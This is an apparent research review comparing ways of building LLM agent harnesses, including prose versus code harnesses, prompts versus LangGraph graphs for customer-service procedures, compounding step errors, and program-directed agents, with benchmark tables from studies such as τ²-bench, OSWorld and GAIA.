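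The result does show a risk in moving code to a new model unchanged. A program that depends on a particular exchange can fail completely when the model doesn't produce it. A document only needs to include an instruction to check the work and then finish, because Codex CLI already handles the mechanics of finishing for OpenAI's models. But a developer might need only an hour to fix such a program, and the comparison used the unrepaired version.

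Optimised harnesses usually still work when the model changes. Lee and colleagues also searched for a harness that retrieves worked examples for olympiad mathematics, and the one they chose helped all five models they tested, by an average of 4.7 points. GPT-5.4-mini gained the least, at 1.6 points. *MemoHarness* (2026) optimised a harness with GPT-5.3-Codex and gave it unchanged to six other models. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, by between 3.8 and 23.3 points. *Harness^2* (2026) reports that a harness refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash also helped three other models on office-style work, by widely varying amounts. The failure on Terminal-Bench is therefore better explained by one stopping protocol than by a general weakness in code harnesses.

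### The prose versions ran on a different agent

Even without the stopping problem, the comparison would not isolate the effect of prose, because the code versions did not run on Codex CLI. The prompt version's 10-point lead over Live-SWE-agent could come from the prose, from Codex CLI, or from how well Codex CLI suits the model.

The underlying agent alone can produce differences this large. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four harnesses, including Codex CLI, on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. With a MiniMax model, the harness OpenCode averaged 18.0 points more than DeepAgents over four attempts. The ranking of harnesses depended on the model. Codex CLI tied for the highest average success with a Qwen model, while other harnesses led with Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax. A survey of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026),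 also found gaps between harnesses on the same model that were well above most reported standard errors. This evidence is weaker because the entries come from different teams with different settings. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and Han mostly found much smaller effects, which makes it harder to guess how much Codex CLI contributed there.

One reason for such effects is that models learn particular ways of acting during training. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared a harness with special tools for reading, searching and editing files to one with only a command line. For a Mistral model, the special tools improved success on SWE-bench by 23.2%, but the command line alone did better on Terminal-Bench by 6.7%. The largest Nemotron model in the study did better on both benchmarks with only the command line. Codex CLI also works mainly through a terminal, which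 may simply suit gpt-5.4-mini.

The model may also have reasoned less in the code version, although Pan and colleagues list a single reasoning setting, "xhigh", for all their experiments. In the table, the code version wrote about an eighth as many tokens as the prompt version on SWE-bench Verified. If those counts include reasoning, the model did far less of it inside Live-SWE-agent than inside Codex CLI, which could account for several points of the score gap. If the code harness didn't record the reasoning, the difference in tokens is much weaker evidence.

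A condition in which Codex CLI received the task without a harness document would help to separate these causes, but the experiment did not include one. If Codex CLI alone solved 77% of the SWE-bench tasks, the document would have added nothing to the score, and the experiment would mainly show that Codex CLI is a better agent for this model than Live-SWE-agent. In the first version of their paper, Pan and colleagues warned that a strong shared runtime might produce behavior that readers credit to the harness text.

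Evidence also suggests that the code around a model matters more than its prompt. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) compared improving only the prompt with adapting the software that executes actions, returns feedback and controls the run. Improving the prompt raised accuracy, but adapting the software raised it further in all seven environments. This is consistent with the results for prose harnesses, because Codex CLI supplies those same functions in code. But it makes it less likely that the harness document was the main reason for the high scores.

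### Adding and removing parts of the document

Prose harnesses have a practical advantage for research, which is that an experimenter can add or remove a section and leave the rest alone. Pan and colleagues used this to test modules, each a short set of instructions added to a basic document:

- File-backed state makes the agent write its progress and handoffs to named files and reopen them later.
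- The verifier is a separate agent that checks a proposed answer without repairing it.
- Self-evolution allows up to five attempts, with the agent examining why one failed before it plans the next.
- Multi-candidate search produces several different solutions, five by default, and picks one.
- Context compression replaces a long history with a summary.
- Markdown memory keeps notes on facts and decisions in a single file.

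On SWE-bench Verified, most of the changes in score were tiny. The verifier added 0.2 points, which would be one task in 500. The score fell from 73.0% to 72.0% with context compression and by 2.8 points with Markdown memory. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of this size between identical runs, so even the loss from Markdown memory might disappear in a rerun.

The OSWorld percentages look more impressive, but they all fit a set of only 36 tasks, where one task is worth 2.8 points. On that basis, the verifier's 8.4-point gain is a net three tasks, Markdown memory's 5.6-point gain is two, and compression's drop from 44.4% to 36.1% is a loss of three. Even if the verifier fixed three tasks and broke none, a split that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

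File-backed state improved both scores, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it preserves information more reliably than summaries or free-form notes. Thirty-six tasks are too few to establish this, but it is plausible, since a summary can drop a detail that the final test depends on.

The first edition of the paper, from March 2026, tested several of the same modules. On SWE-bench, self-evolution gave the best return, raising the score at little extra cost. Multi-candidate search had the worst combination of cost and score, and the verifier was also poor value. The verifier went from a weak addition in that edition to a slightly positive one in the revision, but the change is probably just noise.

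Pan and colleagues infer from individual cases that a module helps when its criterion for success is close to the benchmark's. Otherwise, extra checking can make a run more orderly without making it more correct. On one problem from Django, a Python web framework, the verifier reran the relevant tests, inspected the database query that the fix produced, and approved the fix. The benchmark also scored the fix as correct. On a problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, the verifier reported that the bug was solved, but one of the benchmark's tests still failed. The basic version had solved that problem without a verifier.

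They also caution that removing a module doesn't strictly isolate its effect. Adding a section also makes the document longer and changes which instructions stand out, and those changes may account for some of the effect.

### What the revision changed

The March edition contains a more striking result for prose, and it still circulates. On OSWorld, the code version of OS-Symphony, a harness for operating desktops, scored 30.4% and the prose version scored 47.2%. The gap is about six tasks, because the archive of runs that Pan and colleagues describe covers only 36 tasks.

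Their account of those runs suggests that most of the gain came from using a different method. The original harness took a screenshot, checked whether the last step had worked, chose the next mouse or keyboard action, and tried again if it had clicked in the wrong place. The prose version often stopped using the graphical interface. In one task, the original kept struggling to select the right window, while the prose version changed the system's settings from the command line and confirmed that the remote-login service was running. In another, the original found a suitable tutorial but couldn't drag objects accurately on a slide, while the prose version edited the presentation file directly and then checked the result. An agent with a terminal can do this whether its control flow is in prose or in code, so the advantage probably comes from Codex CLI.

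The revision replaces OS-Symphony with the SeeAct-style harness, and prose loses its advantage. Code scores 47.1%, and prose run by the runtime scores 46.3%. The prose score is nearly the same as in the first edition, while the code score is almost 17 points higher. The two editions also appear to use different sets of tasks, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but the large gap in the first edition seems to have depended on a weak code harness.

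The revision also adds Terminal-Bench and the plain-prompt condition. The March edition compared each code harness with its prose version under the dedicated runtime, which left open the possibility that the runtime was essential. In the plain-prompt condition, an ordinary coding agent given the same document does at least as well. The paper's main claim is now that the versions achieve comparable results.

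Neither edition appears to have been independently replicated. Later work tends to cite the paper for its premise instead of testing it again. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), for example, cites it as outside support for the idea that a harness's design can be written in natural language. The original experiments support that idea, since the prose agents completed long tasks at competitive rates, but they don't show whether prose and code would score differently on the same underlying agent.

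## Should a fixed customer-service procedure go in the prompt or in a graph?

Unlike most software repairs, many customer-service requests follow a known sequence of steps, because the company has already decided what its staff should ask, check and offer. A developer can put the whole procedure into the prompt or build a graph that gives the model one step at a time. One 2026 study found the prompt clearly better, and another the graph. They probably disagree mostly because they tested different kinds of graph and only the second gave its agents tools that could fail.

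### The same flowchart in a prompt and in LangGraph

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, wrote three procedures as flowcharts. The travel booking and Zoom technical support flowcharts have 14 nodes each, and the insurance claims flowchart has 55. In a companion paper, *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) count 86 routes without repeated nodes through the travel flowchart and 2,381 through the insurance one.

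Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. In the prompt version, every call included the whole flowchart as numbered steps, and the model worked out which step it was on. In the graph version, LangGraph kept track of the current node and gave the model only that node's instructions, along with a short general prompt. When a node had several outgoing edges, a second call to Sonnet read the conversation and picked one. At the first such node in travel booking, for example, the model checks whether it has the destination, dates, number of travelers and budget, and replies accordingly. The second call then labels the situation, perhaps as "missing_info", and LangGraph follows the edge with that label.

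Sonnet also played the customers, without being given the flowchart. Each customer had an invented trip, fault or claim. Each version handled 200 conversations per procedure. Sonnet then graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, use of the customer's information, consistency, handling of changes, and naturalness, without being told which version had produced it. Dennis and colleagues counted a task-success score of 3 or lower as a failure. In the table, calls, tokens and costs are averages per conversation.

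| Procedure | Version | Failures | Task success (Sonnet as judge) | Task success (GPT-4.1 as judge) | Model calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Prompt | 11.5% | 4.53 | 4.89 | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| | Graph | 24.0% | 4.17 | 4.69 | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | Prompt | 0.5% | 4.92 | 4.86 | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| | Graph | 9.0% | 4.62 | 4.60 | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
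| Insurance | Prompt | 5.0% | 4.78 | 4.81 | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |
| | Graph | 17.0% | 4.42 | 4.64 | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |

The prompt version scored higher on all five criteria in all three procedures, by 0.16 to 0.63 points. Its scores ranged from 4.53 to 5.00, and the graph's from 4.17 to 4.84. With 200 conversations per version, the differences in failure rates are too large to be due to chance.

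The graph version made more model calls because of its routing, and its insurance conversations took 121 seconds on average, compared with 53 for the prompt version. The prompt version used more tokens because it resent the flowchart with every call, which made it 1.3 to 1.4 times as expensive as the graph version, according to the table. The companion paper gives higher costs for the prompt version on travel and Zoom, which would make it 1.7 and 1.9 times as expensive, respectively. Both estimates ignore discounts for cached text, which would reduce the difference.

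A judge might give higher scores to text from its own model, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again with the same instructions. Eleven of the 15 differences still significantly favored the prompt, and none favored the graph. Sonnet had given the prompt version a perfect average for naturalness in all three procedures, but GPT-4.1 gave both versions about 4, so the prompt's advantage there nearly disappeared. The prompt kept much more of its lead in consistency, and in insurance that lead grew from 0.43 to 0.58 points.

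### What went wrong in the failed conversations

In one insurance conversation, a customer called David reports that he hit a deer. The graph version confirms his identity and policy, records the circumstances and the damage, and tells him that he doesn't need a police report. David asks how long the process will take, and the agent explains the timeline. The graph then moves to a node for determining coverage, where the agent asks David for information he has already given. The conversation keeps repeating itself and ends after 20 turns without a settlement. With the whole flowchart in its prompt, the model resolves the same claim in 26 turns.

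In the graph version, the model probably still had David's answers in its context, since at least some node prompts refer to "the conversation so far", but it didn't have the rest of the procedure. At the coverage node, its instructions didn't show that an earlier phase had already collected these details or that a settlement should come next, so repeating the questions was a reasonable way to follow those instructions. The routing call could then choose only among the edges leaving that node. A model with the full flowchart can skip a step the customer has already covered.

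The examples from the other two procedures are weaker evidence of lost information. In the travel conversation, four friends want to visit Spain, and Dennis and colleagues say the graph agent lost track of whether their €2,600 was per person or for the group. But the agent had believed the simulated customer, who had just described it as a total for four people and only later insisted that it was per person.

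In the Zoom example, both agents suggested checking the Mac's microphone permissions. One customer found the permission switched off, turned it on and was satisfied. The graph agent's customer replied that Chrome already had permission, so the agent had to look for another cause. There was no real computer, so whether the fix worked depended on the simulated customer's reply. Chance differences like this should affect both versions about equally, so they don't explain the overall gap, but they make it hard to say how many failures came from the graph agent's narrow view of the procedure.

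### A test of one kind of graph

The model chose the branches in both versions, but in the graph version it saw less of the procedure when choosing, and it chose in a separate call from the one that wrote the reply. The two calls could disagree. In the reply call, the model could decide that the customer had given enough information and present some trips, then decide in the branch call that something was missing. The study did not test having a program pick the branch without a model call, for example by comparing an amount with a limit.

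A result in the companion paper also makes it hard to blame the LangGraph failures on node-by-node control in general. Dennis and colleagues led Qwen 2.5 3B, a very small open model, through the travel flowchart with their own program, which supplied node prompts and routed at every turn. Qwen failed in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Sonnet in LangGraph and 11.5% for Sonnet with the whole flowchart in its prompt. A much weaker model should not be better at routing, so some of the 48 LangGraph failures may come from how the researchers built that particular graph.

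The cut-off for failure also distorts this comparison, because a 3 counted as a failure even though the grading instructions say that most competent conversations deserve a 3 or a 4. The small model averaged only 3.93 on task success, so nearly all of its conversations scored exactly 4, the lowest passing score. Sonnet in LangGraph had more failures, but at least 80 of its conversations scored 5. GPT-4.1 graded the travel conversations more leniently. Its average of 4.69 for the graph version means that it failed at most 31 conversations, compared with the 48 that Sonnet failed.

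The judge graded whether the agent completed the procedure and remembered what the customer had said. The agents had no tools or databases, so the judge had no policy record against which to check their answers. In a conversation about a stolen car, a model trained on the insurance procedure promised up to $40 a day for a rental car, apparently an invented figure, and received a 5 for task success. An agent in a travel conversation also received a 5 after placing Kyoto's Gion Festival, which is in July, in late May or early June. The prompt version may also have had a small advantage on task success, because its prompt included an explicit instruction to follow the procedure through to an end state, which is how the judge defined task success.

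Dennis and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They used synthetic procedures and customers, they tested only one framework, and the flowchart has to fit in the model's context, although even the insurance procedure takes only about 4,000 tokens. They say orchestration may still help with tools and external state, processes that use several different models, open-ended tasks, and weaker models. But they expect similar failures in any system that supplies instructions one node at a time and routes with extra model calls.

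They conclude more broadly that orchestration may once have been necessary and that models "may have outgrown the scaffolding". The experiment can't establish this because its main comparison used only one model as the agent. It would have to show that older models benefit from the same graph.

### JourneyBench, where the graph did better

Older models did benefit from a graph in *Beyond IVR*, by Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026). IVR stands for interactive voice response, the phone menus that callers navigate by pressing numbers. The paper introduces JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated support conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecommunications. A language model drafted ten procedures as graphs, and five contact-center workers reviewed each one. JourneyBench uses three of the four graphs that all five reviewers approved.

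The static agent receives the entire procedure in one prompt, with the branches written as if–then statements, and has access to every tool. The dynamic agent receives one node's instructions and tools at a time. This resembles the comparison by Dennis and colleagues, but here code chooses the next node by evaluating a condition on a tool's result. In the loan procedure, a tool returns a risk level, and the program moves to one node if the level is "acceptable" and to another if it is "high", without using the model to choose.

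Each correct path also comes in versions where a tool fails or the customer can't supply required information. The agent should then stop before any step that depends on what is missing. GPT-4o plays the customer, and code compares the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence. A conversation scores zero if any call is missing, extra or misplaced. Otherwise, the score is the share of tool inputs that were correct.

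| Model | Version | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing | Average over the three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Static | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 | 0.564 |
| | Dynamic | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Static | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.437 |
| | Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Static | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 | 0.253 |
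| | Dynamic | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | Static | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 | 0.252 |
| | Dynamic | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.330 |

GPT-4o-mini with the graph beat the larger GPT-4o without it. For both GPT models, the graph helped only in conversations where a tool failed or information was missing. In those conversations, the static agent often continued anyway. The dynamic agent is much less likely to do this because it can't use the next node's tools until the condition for reaching that node is true. It also made fewer mistakes such as copying an example credit score of 700 from a tool's description when the customer had said 720.

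The scoring favors the dynamic agent because the graph that controls it also defines the correct sequence of tool calls. A static agent that sensibly retried a failed tool would presumably get a zero for the extra call. The static agent also had no separate reasoning step before it acted, because Balaji and colleagues considered that too slow for live support. They work at Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design on more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so they have an interest in the result. Still, a lender would want its agent to stop when a credit check fails, and the scoring alone is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's 35-point difference in those cases.

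### Whether stronger models still need help

Both studies change two things at once, because their graphs hide the rest of the procedure from the model and also track the model's position in it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separates the two by leaving the entire procedure in the prompt in every version. The agent manages a purchasing project over 44 turns, in which the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again without wanting it repeated. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step it should and none that it shouldn't, which code checks by matching completion codes.

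In the first version, the agent has only the instructions and the conversation. In the second, it also gets an accurate checklist at every turn. In the third, a program gives it a conclusion drawn from the state of the requested step, such as "already done". The fourth adds a gate that blocks actions the program classifies as invalid. The table shows success rates for ten-step projects.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
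|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction for the current request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one episode, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the step again. With the checklist, the agent noted that the step was marked as done and then repeated it. With a direct instruction, it told the user that the work was complete. Both versions gave the model the same information, but the checklist left it to infer that the step didn't need repeating.

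The second column supports part of the argument that models are outgrowing external control. When the model could reason before each reply, the gap between the first and last versions shrank from 60 points to 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed all 32 of its episodes with reasoning and no outside help when the brief said that each step should happen only once, but only 16 when the brief left that out. But on projects with 15 steps and more dependencies between them, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded 63% of the time with only the conversation and 95% with the program's instructions. A strong model may therefore manage a short, clear procedure alone and still need help with a longer one that has more dependencies.

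The program and the LangGraph agent are both vulnerable to errors in the model call that works out which step each message refers to. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the users' requests, this call still identified the right step about 97.7% of the time. But success fell from 92% to 58% with the program's instructions, and from 100% to 78% with the gate. The agent with only the conversation was not significantly affected. If errors were independent, a 2.3% error rate per turn would cause at least one mistake in nearly two-thirds of 44-turn conversations. After a mistake, an agent that follows its instructions closely will follow the wrong one, much as the insurance agent followed its coverage node.

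Kang and colleagues tested this with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and with tools and a database. They compared their full system, in which a second model follows the workflow graph on the agent's behalf, with a variant that put the graph in the agent's own prompt. On τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, Pass^4 was 62%, 72.5% and 67.5% with the full system, 48%, 35% and 32.5% with the graph in the prompt, and 46%, 57.5% and 25% with only the ordinary policy text. Giving the agent the graph without any tracking therefore helped a little in airline and telecom, but lowered the retail score by nine of the 40 tasks.

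The extra help cost roughly $0.40 per conversation. Some of the gain might come simply from having a second model look at the conversation, so Kang and colleagues also ran the second model with the policy text in place of the graph. The agent then scored only 35% on telecom tasks, so most of the gain there depended on tracking a position in the graph. The benefit also varied between agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a successor to the model that Dennis and colleagues used, the full system raised Pass^4 on airline tasks from 72% to 78%, a net gain of three tasks out of 50. This small gain is consistent with stronger agents needing less help, but a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

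### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Agent's model | Who tracks the position in the procedure | Tools | Scoring | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LangGraph, with a model call for each branch | None | A model's grades | Whole procedure in the prompt |
| Balaji and colleagues | GPT-4o and three others | Code, using tool results | Yes, sometimes failing | Exact sequence of tool calls | Graph, mainly when something went wrong |
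| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly two Qwen models | Code, after a model identifies the step | Only in some tests | Exact record of completed steps | Outside tracking, by less when the model reasons |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | A second model, with its position stored in code | Yes | Final state of the database | Outside tracking |

The most important difference is probably whether a model or code chooses the branch. In the one graph that did worse than a prompt, a model chose without information that would have helped it choose well. Balaji and colleagues also withheld information, namely the rest of the procedure, but their branches depended on values in a tool's output, which code reads reliably. Zhang and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, left the agent with the full instructions and added tracking. This explanation fits the results but isn't established, because no study tested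 all of these choices with one model.

The comparison also depends on the tools and the scoring method. Judging the conversation reveals the repeated questions and awkward transitions that a graph tends to cause, while checking tool calls reveals errors that a graph tends to prevent, such as continuing a loan application after a failed identity check. An agent could do well on one measure and badly on the other in the same conversation.

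If a procedure is mostly conversation and fits easily in the prompt, the results favor trying the prompt first with a strong model. A prompt is less work to build, and the graph tested by Dennis and colleagues produced worse conversations for a modest saving. When tool results determine the next step, it makes sense for code to read them and choose the branch. None of these studies shows that hiding the rest of the procedure from the model helps by itself.

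A company can also train a small model to follow the procedure without the flowchart or an orchestrator. Dennis and colleagues generated 3,000 insurance conversations from the flowchart and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. It failed in 9% of test conversations, compared with 5% for the prompt and 17% for the graph, and they estimate that it costs 1/462 as much to run as the prompt version. However, when GPT-4.1 judged task success, the graph scored higher than the small model, 4.64 to 4.16. Changing the procedure also requires retraining the model, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors or three to four hours on one.

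Some reasons for using a graph are unrelated to the quality of the conversation. Pearson and colleagues say that LangGraph is not meant to improve the model's output. A system handling an insurance claim, for example, has to save the claim's state while it waits three days for a repair estimate. None of the 1,200 conversations in the LangGraph comparison had to resume after an interruption like that.

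## What changes when a program directs every step?

In the customer-service graphs, code kept track of the agent's position, but a model sometimes still picked the branch. A stricter design leaves all control flow to code, as the refund program does. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this design mostly from principle. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Peng Qi and colleagues, 2026) also supports it and reports larger experiments, which found that a stored program can save a lot of money on recurring tasks. On one-off office tasks, it cost more than an ordinary agent and succeeded less often.

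### Why errors might compound

Junjia Qi and colleagues distinguish steps that must happen exactly as specified, such as looping and counting, from steps with no single correct output, such as writing a summary. In one of their examples, an agent must fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A `for` loop visits all eight pages every time. A model that directs the loop samples each next step from a probability distribution, so it might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth, or write the report too early. Better prompts and stronger models make such mistakes rarer, but they can't guarantee eight repetitions.

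The risk of failure grows with the length of the task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error makes the run fail, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step run succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
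| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to reach a more optimistic conclusion, that small gains in step accuracy greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. In the table, making errors ten times rarer makes the feasible task ten times longer. A stronger model's errors still compound, but the task may end well before they matter.

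The formula also applies to the model calls inside a program. If a program makes 100 calls and each is right 99% of the time, all 100 are right in only 37% of runs. Moving the loop into code removes mistakes about what to do next, but the eight summaries can still be wrong.

### Agents repair some of their mistakes

Real agents don't fit the formula's assumptions, because they can notice and fix errors, and because one error makes another more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests that runs tend to either go fine or go badly off course.

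*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements, from 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, terminal work and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. The agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. The figure was 72% in software engineering, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem, and 19% in terminal work, where feedback was poorer.

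Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If these rates held throughout a run of 28 steps, the average length there, about 43% of runs would contain no mistakes. If the same number of mistakes occurred independently, only about a quarter of runs would contain none. So the simple formula overestimates how many runs go wrong and underestimates how likely further mistakes are after the first.

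Agents don't reliably repair their mistakes. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied caught a mistake without a prompt from the environment in only about one run in seven. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of systems with several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents recover. Small models seem to be worse at repair. In a preliminary test for *ReflectPO* (2026), a training method, Qwen3-8B made an error in 96% of its τ²-bench runs and later repaired only about 19% of its wrong steps, according to a judge model.

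A developer can also build error correction into the system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combines it with splitting a task into the smallest possible steps. Without correction, a model that got 99.99% of steps right would have practically no chance of finishing a million steps without an error. The system's reliability therefore depends heavily on the checks between steps, which a developer can add whether a program or a model picks the next step.

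### A context that follows the program's calls

A program that directs the agent can also choose what the model sees on each call. Junjia Qi and colleagues do this with a call tree, which records which function called which. A model call receives the full context of the functions above it in the tree, plus a short summary of any finished work those functions started.

For example, a program could work through the refund shop's inbox. Its main function calls a second function for each customer, and that function calls the model twice, first to read the message and then to draft a reply. During the first call, the model's context contains the inbox task and the current case. The program then replaces the details of that call with a one-line summary, so the second call receives the inbox task, the case and the summary. When the program moves on to the next customer, it reduces the whole finished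 case to a summary as well. A model-directed agent would normally keep every message, lookup and reply in one growing history.

Junjia Qi and colleagues say that context length therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, and no longer on the number of steps. This holds only if each function starts only a few others. After 1,000 customers, the inbox function would have 1,000 summaries unless the program discarded them. A summary can also leave out a detail that a later call needs. A model call that sees too little of the whole task can go wrong, as when the insurance agent kept asking David for the same information, although the harness here does keep the full history for debugging.

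The program's path is also less fixed than the paper's slogans suggest. A function can have the model choose the next stage, so a wrong choice can still misdirect the run, though only to a stage the code allows. Unlike a LangGraph graph, the tree grows during the run as functions call one another. Junjia Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and accept that a model may be the better orchestrator for open-ended research or brainstorming.

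An agent that used this design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark within 15 steps. The best competitor listed, Holo3-35B-A3B, scored 80.4%, and Sonnet 4.6 without the program scored 72.1%, both with up to 100 steps. The competitors' scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the comparison doesn't control for differences in tools, instructions or settings.

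The overall scores don't cover the same tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the agent's 86.8% covers only the three OSWorld domains it targets, which are the Chrome browser, the operating system, and work across several applications. No single weighting of those three domains reproduces the competitors' overall scores, so those scores must include other parts of the benchmark.

| OSWorld domain | Program with Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard |
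|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100.0% | 91.7% |

The program still leads by 8 to 20 points on the same domains with the same model. But the lead could come from better tools for reading the screen or from instructions written for these domains. Attributing it to program control would require testing a version with the same tools in which the model directs the loop.

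### A test that changed only who was in control

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on a different task, translating old COBOL programs into Python. In one version of the system, a pipeline applies, validates and tests the model's code in a fixed order. In the other, the model chooses which tools to use, in what order, when to retry and when to stop. Both versions use the same models, prompts, tools and source programs, and Lwin and Kumar repeated each translation several times.

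| Model | Test outputs correct: fixed pipeline | Test outputs correct: model in control | Runs passing every test: fixed pipeline | Runs passing every test: model in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The fixed pipeline produced slightly more correct outputs on average and did slightly better in its worst runs, but the model-controlled version more often produced a program that passed every test. These differences are all small, from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The paper's abstract emphasises the worst runs and leaves out how often programs passed every test, which is probably the more important result for somebody who needs a working translation.

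The model-controlled version had a higher success rate than the fixed pipeline, which suggests that errors in control flow were not the main problem. This result fits the view that a model can use test failures to repair its work, at least when the task is fairly short and has good tests. The clearest benefit of the fixed pipeline was that it used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens per successful translation.

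### How a model writes a program and reuses it

Junjia Qi and colleagues mainly have a developer write the control flow. Peng Qi and colleagues, at the software company Uniphore, have a model write the whole program from a task and then keep that program for similar tasks. In their system, a model called the designer writes and edits Python, and an executor runs it.

The program lists its parameters at the top, separate from the logic that uses them. One GSM-Symbolic problem asks what percentage of a whale's length a group of remoras, a kind of fish, would cover end to end. The parameters are the whale's length in feet, the number of remoras, and the length of each remora in inches. With a 10-foot whale and eight 3-inch remoras, the program prints 20. For a version with an 80-foot whale and 30-inch remoras, only the two lengths have to change, and the same logic prints 25.

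Before storing a program, the system tests it from start to finish. If the program crashes, or if a model acting as critic finds a fault, the designer revises it. The designer must also propose variants of the task and solve them with the same program, which helps catch programs that look general but aren't. For example, a program that lists the number of remoras as a parameter but always multiplies by eight would give the wrong answer when a variant has nine, and the system would reject it.

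When a later task from the same family arrives, the system first tries the stored program. One short model call fills in the program's parameters with the new values, and another checks the result. If this doesn't work, the designer edits the program, and the new version must still solve the earlier tasks. A program can also call a model for a step that is hard to express in code. About 7% of the programs written for GAIA did so, and none of the 4,999 written for GSM-Symbolic did.

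Requiring programs to keep solving earlier tasks had a clear effect. Peng Qi and colleagues extended GAIA with 378 slightly altered questions, such as asking for the newest disc in a spreadsheet instead of the oldest. Programs from the full system solved 46.9% of the earlier questions in their family, compared with 30.5% for programs written separately for each question. On questions the programs hadn't yet seen, the rates were 33.2% and 30.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On GSM-Symbolic, where only names and numbers change, the full system's programs solved 95.8% of unseen versions, compared with 84.2% for the separately written ones.

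### The comparison with a prompted agent

Both sides of the main comparison use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompted agent is built on Claude Code and chooses its own steps, except on τ²-bench, where it is the benchmark's standard agent. The τ²-bench scores are Pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts. The cost column divides the prompted agent's cost by the program's, so a value above 1 means the program was cheaper.

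| Benchmark | Tasks | Prompted agent | Program | p-value | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | 114 | 47.4% | 71.9% | 0.0001 | 12.93 |
| τ²-bench airline | 50 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 1.000 | 5.66 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 5,000 | 97.3% | 98.3% | 0.0011 | 6.97 |
| GAIA | 165 | 76.4% | 72.7% | 0.377 | 0.90 |
| GAIA, altered questions | 378 | 59.5% | 57.1% | 0.281 | 1.24 |
| WorkArena L1 | 31 | 84.9% | 62.4% | 0.041 | 0.41 |
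| WorkArena with loops and branches | 42 | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.453 | 1.02 |

The telecom results favor the program most. Its average success was 81.6%, compared with 60.8% for the prompted agent, so most of the improvement in Pass^4 came from solving more tasks. The program was also somewhat steadier, since its Pass^4 was 88% of its average success, compared with 78% for the prompted agent. On airline tasks, both averaged 68.5% success, and their Pass^4 scores differ by one task.

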